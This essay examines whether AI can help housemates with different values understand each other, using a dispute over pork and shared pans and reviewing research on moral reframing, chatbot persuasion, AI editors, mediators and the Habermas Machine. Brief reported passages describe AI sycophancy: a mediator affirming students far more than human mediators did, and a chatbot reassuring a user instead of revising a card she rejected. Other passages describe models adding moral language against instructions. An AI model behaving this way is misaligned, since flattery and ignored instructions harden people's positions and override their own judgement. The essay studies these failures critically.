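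Conservatives who read the loyalty message put their likelihood of voting for Trump at 56 out of 100 on average, compared with 75 for those who read the fairness message. The choice of message had no clear effect on moderates or liberals. In a second experiment, which used messages against Hillary Clinton, liberals supported her less after reading a fairness message about her paid speeches to Wall Street banks than after reading a loyalty message.

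A gap of 19 points is large, but only 85 conservatives took part in the first experiment. Voelkel and Feinberg also had no group that read nothing, so some of the gap may come from conservatives reacting against the fairness message. And one message accused its target of dodging the draft while the other alleged discrimination against Muslims, so readers did not see the same reason in two sets of moral terms. The experiments are evidence about which arguments persuade people, but they provide little evidence about whether a reason from one framework can be put in the terms of another.

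Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025), in *Moral reframing accuracy is enhanced through an educational intervention*, review a largely favourable literature. In one experiment, a message that appealed to purity by describing disgusting pollution removed the significant difference between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes to the environment. In another, canvassers asked people on their doorsteps about their values, then argued for abortion rights in terms of a value the person had expressed, which worked better than a standard message. The review also mentions a few studies that found no effect. *Green and Good?* (2024) reports mixed results from a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults. Climate messages that matched people's moral foundations did no better on perceived effectiveness or policy support, but mismatched ones seemed less effective to their readers.

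Part of the trouble may be that researchers often guess people's values from their politics. In *Red, blue, and morally alike*, Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) instead asked people for their top moral value. In three experiments with 3,455 participants, most liberals and most conservatives gave the same answer, care and compassion. Climate messages that appealed to a person's actual top value modestly increased outcomes such as concern and support for climate policies. Messages based on a wrong assumption about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

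This result fits an objection in a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, *Objection 3*. Reframing is usually thought to work because the argument matches the listener's moral convictions. But the evidence on how moral concerns vary between groups does not imply that a conservative will respond more to purity than to harm, because a group can care about purity more than its opponents do and still care about harm more than purity.

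The doorstep experiment is the better model for a mediator because the canvassers listened before they argued. A system that classified Amina as religious and sent her an appeal to "a pure kitchen" would be relying on a stereotype. She might care more about Eva's feelings, and the mediator could find out by asking her.

### Can a chatbot do the reframing?

Researchers were building systems to write morally framed arguments before chatbots became popular. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) extended Project Debater, an automated debating system, so that a user could choose a topic, a side and the moral foundations to appeal to. The program searched 400 million news articles for relevant sentences, discarded those that appealed to other moral foundations and assembled the rest into an argument. Morally framed arguments seemed more effective when they challenged the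 reader's position, but only three liberals and three conservatives judged them. The system could select arguments that people had already made, but it could not take one person's reason and restate it for someone with different values.

A modern language model can adapt its argument during a conversation. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o in November 2024. The study randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to a chat of about six exchanges on transgender rights or to no conversation. Everyone first completed a moral foundations questionnaire, and the chatbot received the scores of the people it talked to. It was instructed to increase support for transgender rights by appealing to each person's values, so it was a persuader rather than a mediator.

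Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and feelings towards transgender people became about 4 to 5 points warmer on a 100-point scale. A week later, the gains were smaller and no longer reliably distinguishable from zero. By then, more than half of the participants had dropped out. The study also had no group that talked to a chatbot using generic arguments, so it is unclear how much of the initial effect came from the moral tailoring.

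Judging by the transcripts, the tailoring was patchy. Crabtree and colleagues had a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the moral content of each chat. GPT-4o put the most weight on fairness in roughly nine out of ten conversations, whatever the person's own priorities. Its two main themes matched both of the person's top two moral foundations in 36 per cent of chats, one of them in 48 per cent and neither in 16 per cent. Closer matches went with larger immediate gains in warmth, but not with any further gain a week later. The chatbot did not vary its matching at random, so people who got a close match may have differed in other ways. On one measure, people who scored high on purity, loyalty or authority changed less than others.

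One of the printed conversations shows what can go wrong with the less familiar foundations. A participant said they believed in traditional values and natural roles. The chatbot agreed that tradition mattered, then mentioned cultures that gave special roles to people outside the two usual genders, and said some see transgender people as part of a divine order. The reply used the participant's words, but many religious traditionalists would say it changed their meaning. If a mediator defended Amina's pans to Clara in terms of personal freedom, Clara might be persuaded, but Amina might feel the mediator had missed the point of obeying God.

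### Is it honest to argue from values you don't hold?

Amina might object to reframing even if it worked. If she told Ben that separate pans would protect him from bacon fat, she would be giving him a reason that plays no part in her own decision. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) examines how often this concern, the integrity objection, stops people from reframing.

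Researchers asked 249 American liberals to imagine running a workshop on the environment for a conservative audience. Participants could open with a message about greedy corporations and care for the poor, or one about patriotism and duty. Seventy-three per cent chose the patriotic message, mainly because they expected it to work. Those who chose the liberal message were more likely to say they wanted to stay true to their beliefs. One admitted that the patriotic version might be more effective in some communities but found it "too disingenuous".

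Most people do not think of reframing on their own. In experiments by Feinberg and Robb Willer, which Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla describe, fewer than 10 per cent of participants appealed to their opponents' values when asked to write a persuasive message. But people can learn to recognise the technique. In a randomised trial by Selterman and colleagues, students who had taken an online course on moral differences were better at identifying reframed arguments than students still on the waiting list. So a household might not need an AI to keep reframing arguments for it.

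The integrity objection was weaker than we might expect. On a five-point scale, people who chose the patriotic message gave it 3.09 for positive feelings such as sincerity, compared with 3.27 for the message they had rejected. Ratings for feelings such as disgust or dishonesty were near the bottom of the scale for everyone. But the workshop was imaginary, and being insincere with people you will never meet has few consequences, whereas Amina would have to keep living with Ben after he found out.

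A different problem appears in the written comments, where some participants said they chose the patriotic message because they thought conservatives had no compassion to appeal to. They were willing to use the other side's values without respecting the people who held them. A mediator that gave Ben arguments to use with Amina could get his pans approved without changing his opinion of her religion.

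In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), Rawls described an honest form of reframing that he called conjecture. You argue from what you believe to be the other person's outlook, try to show that they could accept the conclusion on their own terms, and say openly that you don't share their premises. A mediator can follow this rule more easily than Amina can, because it doesn't have to speak on her behalf. It could first tell Ben that her reason is obedience to God, and then ask whether he might have a reason of his own to want separate pans. It should also ask about his reasons against them, so that it doesn't become Amina's advocate.

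### What language models do to moral wording

Moral content can also change when nobody intends it to. If Amina asks an AI system to tidy up her message about the pans or make it more polite, the system may change which values stand out.

Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, measured how 12 openly available models changed the moral expression in texts. The models revised, rewrote or continued nearly 21,000 tweets, Reddit posts and news passages, and another program scored each text on five moral foundations before and after.

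The researchers used two measures. The first tracks the overall strength of moral language by averaging the change across the five foundations, with extra weight on scores near the point where a foundation counts as present. The second tracks the order of the foundations by calculating what share of their ten possible pairs is reversed. Suppose Amina's message puts purity first, followed by authority, loyalty, fairness and care. If an edit moved fairness and care to the top and left the rest in order, six of the ten pairs would reverse and the score would be 0.6.

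When the models revised or rewrote a text, the overall strength of its moral content hardly changed, but the order of the moral foundations did. Average scores for this change ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 depending on the model and the task, which means that about one to two and a half in ten pairs of foundations changed order. Measuring only overall strength would not have shown this, because a gain in one foundation can cancel out a loss in another. Continuing a text had a larger effect and added moral content even to passages that had none.

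Instructions did not always help. Greco and colleagues asked the models to make any moral theme more explicit and to return the text unchanged if they found none, but the models still tended to add moral language to neutral texts. When told to play down a particular theme while continuing a text, ten of the twelve models still raised the text's overall moral strength on average. An AI mediator with this tendency could turn a note about a greasy pan into a complaint about respect. A mediator should therefore edit as little as possible and show the writer every change before sending anything.

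The scoring program also has limits. It might give "God forbids it" and "my grandmother wouldn't like it" similar scores for authority, although Amina would see them as very different reasons.

Housemates may speak different languages, which adds another source of error. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave models everyday moral dilemmas from an English-language forum and a Chinese collection, and asked whether the narrator had behaved badly. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's verdict went against the parents in English but in their favor in Chinese.

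To find out why, Li and colleagues varied the language of the story separately from the language of the model's written reasoning. For the nine models that completed every combination, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of harsh verdicts on the forum stories by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the story's language shifted it by 3.5 points. The models mostly became more lenient in Chinese, but the ranking of moral concerns behind their verdicts stayed much the same.

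The explanation is still uncertain. Reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long, so the models may have deliberated less. The experiment also controlled only the reasoning they wrote out and covered only two languages. Even so, a mediator that privately judges whose request is reasonable could favour a different housemate depending on the language it works in. The housemates could ask it to repeat its analysis in each of their languages and show them any differences.

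### How to test a translation

The simplest test is to ask the original speaker. In *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960), Anatol Rapoport proposed that each side in a debate should state the other's position to the other's satisfaction before arguing against it. Amina could read the explanation meant for Ben and correct it before he sees it. The test applies differently to reframing, because she can't be expected to recognise Ben's reasons as her own. The mediator should instead ask whether she minds Ben hearing the reframed argument, and whether it gives a false impression of what she believes.

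In the Moral Graph Elicitation trial, a woman objected to her "Religious Adherence" card, and the chatbot kept reassuring her instead of changing it. A person's approval of such a text means something only if they are free to withhold it, so a mediator should treat the first "no" as a reason to rewrite the text.

A second test is to translate the reason back. The mediator gives Ben's version to a person or a different model that has not seen the original, and asks for Amina's reason in her own terms. If Ben's version says that Amina would like separate pans out of respect for her culture, it might come back as "my family has always kept its pans apart", and Amina would see that it no longer mentioned God or her duty. A reframed argument should fail this test, because it will come back as a reason for being vegan. The failure is harmless if Ben knows that the argument was never Amina's.

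Software can do some of the checking. Li and colleagues found that their stories' moral foundations scores before and after translation had correlations of at least 0.83. They also had two bilingual speakers check a sample and repeated the main experiment with Google Translate. Greco and colleagues' two measures could show whether an edit had strengthened a moral concern or moved it down the order. But in Li and colleagues' human checks, people and models agreed least on purity, the foundation closest to Amina's concern about pans.

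A translation that simply repeats the word *najis* would pass both tests, since Amina would accept it and it would translate back correctly, but it wouldn't help Ben understand. So the mediator should also give him a new case, such as whether Amina would use a pan that has only ever held supermarket beef, and compare his answer with hers. He will say yes if he has understood only that pigs are dirty, but if he has understood that the rule is about what God permits, he will at least want to know how the animal was slaughtered.

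## Can AI reduce misunderstanding and hostility in a conversation?

An accurate explanation of Amina's reasons won't help if Ben has already decided she is being unreasonable and has stopped listening. Researchers have studied this problem mainly among supporters of opposing political parties, who often misunderstand each other on matters far more basic than policy.

### How opponents misjudge and avoid each other

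Americans overestimate how willing their political opponents are to accept blatant moral wrongs, according to *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024). When people learned that just one opponent condemned such wrongs, they became more willing to work with the other side and dehumanised its members considerably less.

Corrections can also help with disputed policies. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* describes research in which Brazilians learned, around the time of their 2022 elections, where their opponents actually stood on controversial issues. The effects were modestly larger than in many similar studies. Information about abortion in the first three months of pregnancy worked best, even though abortion is a textbook moral issue.

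A correction helps only if the listener was wrong. Suppose Clara suspects that Ben wants to ban her sausages. If he merely doesn't want to pay for them, learning this may calm her. If he does want a ban, she has understood him and has a reason to be annoyed. A mediator can therefore reduce misunderstanding without reducing hostility, and people can talk politely and still misunderstand each other.

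People rarely discover these mistakes by themselves, because they avoid the conversations that would reveal them. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* describes American partisans who keep away from their opponents and feel uncomfortable even at the thought of listening to them. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains this partly by social identity. A position on abortion or immigration often shows which group a person belongs to, so a challenge to the position can feel like an attack on the person. Speaking up can also damage someone's reputation. People do see opposing views on social media, but often in posts that ridicule those views.

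Getting people to talk is only a partial remedy for hostility. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) reports two experiments in which supporters of opposing parties talked to each other about their perfect day. Afterwards they felt warmer towards the other party's voters, but not towards its politicians. Similarly, a pleasant dinner might make Ben fonder of Amina without changing his opinion of religious authorities.

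### Before, during or as a third party

An AI system could talk to each housemate alone before they meet, so that they arrive knowing what they want and have thought about the others. During the conversation, it could suggest other wordings before someone sends a message. Or it could join in as a third party, reading every message and writing its own.

These roles need different information and give the system different amounts of influence. A system that prepares Ben needs information only about him. An editor sees both sides of the exchange, but a housemate approves every word. A third party may have information about what everyone wants and can propose terms that nobody has mentioned. It is potentially the most useful of the three, but also the most able to steer people towards the outcome it favours.

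### Suggesting other wordings

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested the editor's role in October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The study recruited 1,574 Americans and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not for an online chat. In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model.

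On every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point to show that the writer had understood it. Another acknowledged that the partner could legitimately see things differently, and the third only made the message more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or keep the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

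Most of the benefit went to the writer's partner. When the writer received at least one suggestion, the partner's rating of the conversation, including how understood and respected they felt, was about 4 percentage points higher than in ordinary chats. Partners also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", a willingness to respect opponents' views and let opponents argue for them. The gain in reciprocity was roughly 6 points in conversations with four suggestions. Writers did not rate their own conversations more highly, but their democratic reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did.

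Neither group's opinions on guns changed more than those of people who chatted without an assistant. Argyle and colleagues had hoped for this, because they wanted to improve the conversation without persuading anybody. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the other effects had lasted.

The effects were modest, and only 44 per cent of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length. The partners also reported feeling understood, but they may not have been. If Ben clicks on a sentence that neatly restates Amina's reason for separate pans, she may feel that he finally understands, even though the model wrote it. The household could guard against this with Rapoport's test, which would require Ben to restate her position himself, to her satisfaction.

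In *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite about 2,000 argumentative Reddit replies by hedging claims, acknowledging the other person's view, asking for details, pointing out common ground, saying thank you or making any agreement explicit. Raters compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favoured the rewrite. The average was 1.6, and hostile replies improved more than mild ones. The rewrites also did better than those GPT-4 produced when simply asked to sound receptive.

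The improvement was smallest, at 1.07, for signs of contempt towards people who hold the opposing view. Perhaps a model can easily remove an insult but has to leave contempt that is part of the argument. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that the most receptive version of a message may not be the most faithful. An automatic check found that fewer than 3 per cent of the rewrites contradicted the original, but it could not detect anything the model had added. Adding "I understand your point about the pans" to a message from Ben would do little harm, but "We both believe in keeping a pure kitchen" would be a new claim, and Amina might hold him to it.

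Tone is only part of what makes people respond well. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) used a language model to vary political messages and studied how people in the United States and Britain replied. Giving reasons, keeping a civil tone and showing willingness to compromise all improved the replies, while the partisanship of a message made no clear difference. Together, the three made a high-quality reply about 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other views, but did not change their political attitudes.

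An AI editor can change Dev's tone without changing what he means, but it cannot supply a reason he doesn't have. If it adds "I'm happy to meet you halfway", it has changed his offer. It should first ask him whether he is willing to compromise, and help him say so only if he is.

### Preparing each side

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER for practising disagreement in private with a chatbot. The user picks a topic, such as abortion or war, and narrows it to a concrete question. A chatbot asks what they believe, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for them to confirm or correct. A separate AI agent uses this summary to create an opponent with its own core values, commitments it will not give up, and a main reason for rejecting the user's position.

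The system finalises this profile before the argument begins, because the chatbot might otherwise gradually adopt the user's wording and assumptions and become a weak opponent. Another agent then argues from the profile and tries to work out whether the disagreement is about facts or values. Afterwards, other models analyse the transcript for areas of agreement and for how far the user acknowledged uncertainty.

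The design follows John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons in *On Liberty* for engaging with opponents. They may be right, they may be partly right, and even if they are wrong, answering them helps us understand our own beliefs. Because none of these reasons requires the two sides to agree, Hohnen-Ford and colleagues reject the usual way of judging chatbots that aim to reduce polarisation, which is to measure how far people move towards the middle of an opinion scale. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the chatbot.

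No one has yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies people's values or makes them better at disagreeing. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Users might treat the exchange as a contest, hold their views more firmly when they feel attacked, or come to prefer the chatbot to people. A simulated Muslim would always have time for Ben's questions and would never be tired after work, so it would do little to prepare him for talking to Amina late in the evening.

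A simpler exercise is to have people argue the other side's case. In *Moral perspective-taking can reduce polarization around climate policy in the United States*, Hurst and Hurst (2026) asked participants to come up with arguments against their own position and put them in moral terms. Across four online studies on fossil fuels and fracking bans, the exercise moderated people's views. It increased cognitive empathy, the ability to see how opponents think, in two of the studies, and made people less resistant to changing their minds in the other two.

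An AI could set Ben this exercise and comment on his answer, although the studies are evidence for the exercise and not for an AI coach. Ben would have to come up with Amina's argument himself instead of clicking on a sentence. But Hurst and Hurst count a change of opinion as a success, while Argyle and colleagues took the absence of one as a sign that they had not manipulated anybody. A mediator should agree with Argyle and colleagues, because its job is to help Ben understand the rule about pans, not to make him a more moderate vegan.

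In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students talked with an AI system and 18 with a professional human mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. The AI system ran on GPT-4o and had four modules. One estimated what the student wanted, another asked the questions, a third checked each message before it was sent, and a fourth wrote a report for a human mediator to use later.

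Afterwards, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident of a good outcome for everyone. The AI guessed the students' preferences with 36 per cent less error than the human mediators did. However, neither the AI nor the humans made the students feel significantly more ready to understand the other side, which is one of the main purposes of such preparation.

The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed the student in 36.6 per cent of its messages, compared with 18.9 per cent for the human mediators. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points on a five-point scale, while students who had talked to a human rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. A housemate who has just been told she is being reasonable may go into the discussion less willing to compromise.

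Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and to ask questions such as what the student would do if the plan failed. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8 per cent. The students' trust no longer rose significantly, though this may only be because the sample was small. The published results do not show whether the new students also became more flexible. None of the students went on to negotiate, so the better test, whether prepared people reach better agreements, has not yet been done.

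The system had no information about the other two roommates. It can therefore prepare everyone in a household at the same time, and it cannot pass one person's secrets to another. But it also cannot detect that Dev would happily accept something Eva is eager to offer.

### Stepping into a heated dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, published in September 2026, James Hale and Jonathan Gratch gave AI and human mediators access to both sides' priorities. They asked 164 people in the United States to play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. In the scenario, the buyer wanted the jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller believes the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other.

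GPT-4o always played the buyer, because human buyers in this scenario often stay too calm to need a mediator. Of the sellers, 59 had no mediator, 50 had a human one and 55 had an AI. The human mediators were novices recruited online. For the AI mediator, a small model, GPT-5-mini, read each new message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote the mediator's message.

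The human and AI mediators had nearly identical instructions. They were to let the two sides settle the matter themselves if possible, and to step in if, for example, the conversation turned hostile, got stuck or showed signs of a misunderstanding. After eight messages, either side could propose a deal or walk away.

Hale and Gratch had GPT-4.1 score the emotion in the sellers' messages just before and just after each intervention. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the AI stepped in, but did not fall significantly when a human did. Since people may calm down after an outburst anyway, Hale and Gratch also checked the chats without a mediator at the points where GPT-5-mini would have intervened, and found no significant fall. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI, but the differences between the three groups were too small to rule out chance.

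These scores need some caution. The negative score combines anger, fear and sadness. When people rated a sample of 50 messages, their ratings matched the model's moderately well for anger (a correlation of 0.58), but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03). Anger is therefore the most reliable part of the result. But the difference in anger alone between the groups had a p-value of 0.07, which means that a difference at least that large would appear about 7% of the time if there were no effect. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%.

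Someone walked away in 47 per cent of the disputes the AI mediated, compared with 54 per cent of those without a mediator and 58 per cent of those with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. The evidence on joint gains, the total value of a deal to both sides, is a little better. When the two sides had different priorities, the AI appeared to help them reach more valuable agreements than the human mediators did, but the result was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The AI was much readier to suggest trade-offs, which may explain the gain, though Hale and Gratch did not test this.

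Trained mediators might have done much better than the novices. GPT-5 might also be unusually good at handling an AI opponent made by the same company, and a human buyer might have been less responsive. The sellers had a small bonus at stake but no real customer or reputation to lose.

### How much room is there for a deal?

Hale and Gratch used the two sides' priorities to calculate each dispute's integrative potential, which is how much both sides could gain by trading. Each side had 100 points, split among the four issues according to how much they cared about each one. The buyer's split was fixed in advance, while each human seller chose their own. The last row of this table shows an invented seller who cares mostly about reputation.

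| | Refund | Buyer's review | Seller's review | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 57 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Average seller | 38.9 | 30.3 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Invented seller | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 |

If b is the buyer's list of numbers and s the seller's, the measure is:

integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)

In this fraction, b · s is the sum of the buyer's number times the seller's number for each issue. |b| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the buyer's four numbers, and |s| is the same for the seller's. The fraction, called cosine similarity, equals 1 when both sides divide their points in the same proportions and 0 when they care about entirely different issues.

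For the buyer and the average seller, b · s is 3,089 and |b| × |s| is about 3,353, so the similarity is 0.92 and the integrative potential is 0.08. For the buyer and the invented seller, the figures are 1,840 and about 4,486, so the similarity is 0.41 and the integrative potential is 0.59.

Suppose the seller gives a full refund and the buyer takes down the bad review. The buyer gets 57 points and the invented seller gets 70, a total of 127. If the buyer won on both issues, the total would be 71, and if the seller won on both, it would be 80. The same trade helps much less with the average seller, producing 87 points compared with 71 or 69 for a one-sided victory.

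The formula compares how much people care about each issue, but not what they want. If Amina and Ben both gave all 100 points to what goes into the common pot, their integrative potential would be zero, even though a lentil stew would satisfy them both. A mediator that relied on this number would give up on a dispute that is easy to solve.

### From refunds to values

Success in a refund dispute may not carry over to the kitchen dispute, because people refuse to trade some values and the points system cannot record that refusal. Amina could put all 100 points on the pot, but the formula would treat that only as a strong preference. A mediator looking for trade-offs would keep asking what she wanted in return, which she might find insulting.

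The buyer and seller will also never meet again, so they can settle the bill even if they still think badly of each other. Amina and Ben live together, and an agreement that Ben accepts while still thinking Amina's religion is silly may not survive their next dispute about the sponge.

Calming people down may also be less helpful in a conflict of values. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encouraged people to express emotion freely. They also quote two mediation scholars, Picard and Siltanen, who think mediators use emotion to discover which values are under threat. If Amina is furious about a pan and merely irritated about the rota, the mediator can tell which of her rules is firm. An AI that soothes her before asking what she is angry about may lose this information.

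The AI in the experiment also often proposed the terms of a deal. In one message it suggested that the buyer apologise while the seller updated the review and gave 20 per cent in store credit. Practitioners call this evaluative mediation, because the mediator suggests solutions as well as helping people talk. It can conflict with the principle that the parties should decide for themselves. It is easier to justify for store credit than for religious duties, where an outsider may not see what a proposal would require someone to give up. Skills such as noticing insults, clearing up misunderstandings and asking people what they mean are more likely to carry over to disputes about values. A convincing test would need real disputes between people who know each other, and trained mediators for comparison.

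### Scoring a model's advice

The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on resolving armed and political conflicts, has suggested how to test whether a model recognises a conflict of values. Its *Values in Conflict* (2026) sets out an example rubric with five criteria, each scored from 0 to 3.

| Criterion | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the conflict | Treats it as a matter of fact, or of somebody being wrong | Names the values, places them in a wider pattern and uses this in its advice |
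| Treating both sides as legitimate | Presents one side as irrational, backward or immoral | Makes a strong, good-faith case for each side |
| Navigating the conflict | Gives generic advice, such as "meet halfway" | Proposes concrete arrangements designed to accommodate both sets of values |
| Helping the user take the other perspective | Stays within one side's view | Helps the user write proposals that make sense to both sides |
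| Recognising its own assumptions | Does not acknowledge any | Explains how its answer would change under other cultural assumptions |

Suppose Eva asks a chatbot about her housemate Amina, who "makes a fuss" over pork in the shared pot. If the chatbot replies that hot water kills all the germs, it scores 0 for detection. If it explains that purity is a religious duty for Amina, suggests a separate pot and helps Eva put the idea in terms Amina would recognise, it scores well on the first four criteria. To score well on the last, it might add that suggesting a separate pot assumes people should each look after their own things, and that in some households sharing everything matters more.

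IFIT describes the rubric as incomplete, and some of the gaps are important. The rubric calls for models to treat "reasonable" opposing values as legitimate but gives no guidance on recognising unreasonable ones. It measures the quality of a reply, not the results of following it. None of the five criteria gives credit for asking questions before giving advice.

That last omission is surprising because IFIT's researchers had already found this fault in practice. In *AI on the Frontline*, Freeman and Bussemaker (2025) gave six leading models scenarios from Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five IFIT researchers scored the answers on ten dimensions of good practice in conflict resolution. All the models gave advice without basic checks that any human mediator would consider essential.

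IFIT repeated the test a year later with the same six product lines (*AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing*, 2026). The average score rose from 26.7 to 37.1 out of 100. The highest score, ChatGPT's 47.0, was below the pass mark of 50. These scores are based on the ten dimensions, not the newer rubric. It would be useful to see whether researchers outside IFIT would give similar marks.

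A model that scores poorly on Sudan could still help with a kitchen dispute, where much less can go wrong and the model has probably read far more about similar cases. But the habit of advising before asking could cause trouble in both settings. For example, a model might suggest a second pot without asking how the pots are washed, and a second pot won't help Amina if Eva washes both with the same sponge.

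## Can an AI write a statement that people with different values all endorse?

After the quarrel about the stew, the housemates may want a written rule. If Eva drafts it, Ben will suspect that it favours her. An AI could instead draft the rule as a common-ground statement, a text that people who disagree can all endorse.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and university colleagues built the Habermas Machine, the best-known system for writing such statements. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wanted officials to justify laws in language accessible to everyone. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024), which introduced the system, reports experiments with 5,734 participants.

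### How the Habermas Machine works

A session starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether voting should be compulsory. Up to five people each mark how far they agree and write an opinion of three to ten sentences, which they send to the system. They never talk to each other.

A generative model takes in all the opinions and writes perhaps 32 candidate statements that combine them in different ways. A reward model then predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's opinion. The system uses these predictions to rank the candidates for each person, then counts the rankings like ballots. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later account by the system's designers, calls this a simulated election.

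In the experiments, participants then voted themselves by ranking several of the machine's statements, and everyone saw the winner. Each person wrote a critique of it. The system used the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write new candidates, and the participants ranked those too. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised winner. Each question took about 15 minutes.

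In the kitchen example, the first winning statement might be that everyone should leave the pans clean. Amina could write in her critique that she can't use a pan that has held pork, even if it is clean, and the revised statement might include a pan just for her.

The designers trained both models on earlier sessions. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong, describes the method. People ranked four statements, and the designers split each ranking into pairs, such as "Ben prefers statement 1 to statement 2". The reward model learned to give each statement a score, r, that fits this formula:

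chance of preferring statement 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the two statements have equal scores, the chance that the person prefers statement 1 is 50 per cent. If statement 1 scores one point higher, the chance is 73 per cent. A large gap means the person's choice is easy to predict, not that they care a great deal about it. The generative model was trained on statements that people had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality, on average.

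Although the reward model was small and dated even in 2024, it predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model with no special training for the task. Tessler and colleagues attributed this to the thousands of human judgments the reward model had learned from. A household doesn't have thousands of past judgments to train a model on, but it hardly needs them, because five people can rank the drafts themselves.

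### Three ways to choose a kitchen rule

Someone still has to decide how to count the rankings, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the system has drafted three rules and predicted each housemate's agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Amina | Ben | Clara | Dev | Eva | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate shelves and pans | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 23 | 4 |
| A meat-free kitchen | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 1 |
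| Cook anything and clean up | 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 24 | 2 |

"Cook anything and clean up" wins by 24 to 23 when the scores are added up, because Clara's and Eva's 7s outweigh Amina's 2. This utilitarian method treats a point of Clara's agreement as equal to a point of Amina's. It also rewards exaggeration, since Amina could force a tie by answering 1 instead of 2.

Another method is to pick the rule that leaves the least satisfied person best off. Separate shelves and pans win, because nobody's agreement falls below 4. Philosophers associate this method with John Rawls, who argued that inequalities in a just society should benefit its worst-off members. The method still needs a common scale, because it compares Ben's 4 with Amina's 2. It also ignores everyone above the minimum, so a rule that all five housemates rated 4 would do just as well.

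In 2022 Michiel Bakker and colleagues built a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that could use either method. Tessler and colleagues now question whether the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's, so the Habermas Machine uses only each person's ranking of the statements.

With rankings, we can compare the rules two at a time. Amina, Ben and Dev prefer the rule requiring separate pans to the rule that allows cooking anything, so separate pans win by 3 to 2. Separate pans also beat the meat-free kitchen by 4 to 1, with only Ben against. A rule that beats every other rule wins under the Schulze method, the voting procedure that the Habermas Machine uses.

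The Schulze method is useful when the comparisons run in a circle. Suppose nine neighbours vote on three drafts, X, Y and Z. They prefer X to Y by 7 to 2, Y to Z by 6 to 3, and Z to X by 5 to 4, so every draft loses to another. The method rates each chain of victories by the victory with the fewest winning votes. The chain from X to Z through Y has victories of 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. The strongest chain from Z to X is the direct victory, with a strength of 5, so X finishes ahead of Z. X also finishes ahead of Y, with a strength of 7 to 5, and wins.

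According to the explainer, the designers chose this method partly because near-copies of a statement do not affect the outcome, which matters when a machine can write 32 similar drafts. If each housemate had voted only for a favourite, separate pans would have had two votes (Amina and Dev), cooking anything two (Clara and Eva) and the meat-free kitchen one. If there had also been a slightly reworded version of the separate-pans rule, and Amina had preferred one version and Dev the other, their votes would have split and "cook anything" would have won. In pairwise comparisons, both versions would still have beaten "cook anything" by 3 to 2.

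Even a good counting method can give the wrong result if the predictions it counts are wrong. If the reward model wrongly predicted a 5 instead of a 3 for Ben on "cook anything", that rule would beat separate pans by 3 to 2. Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

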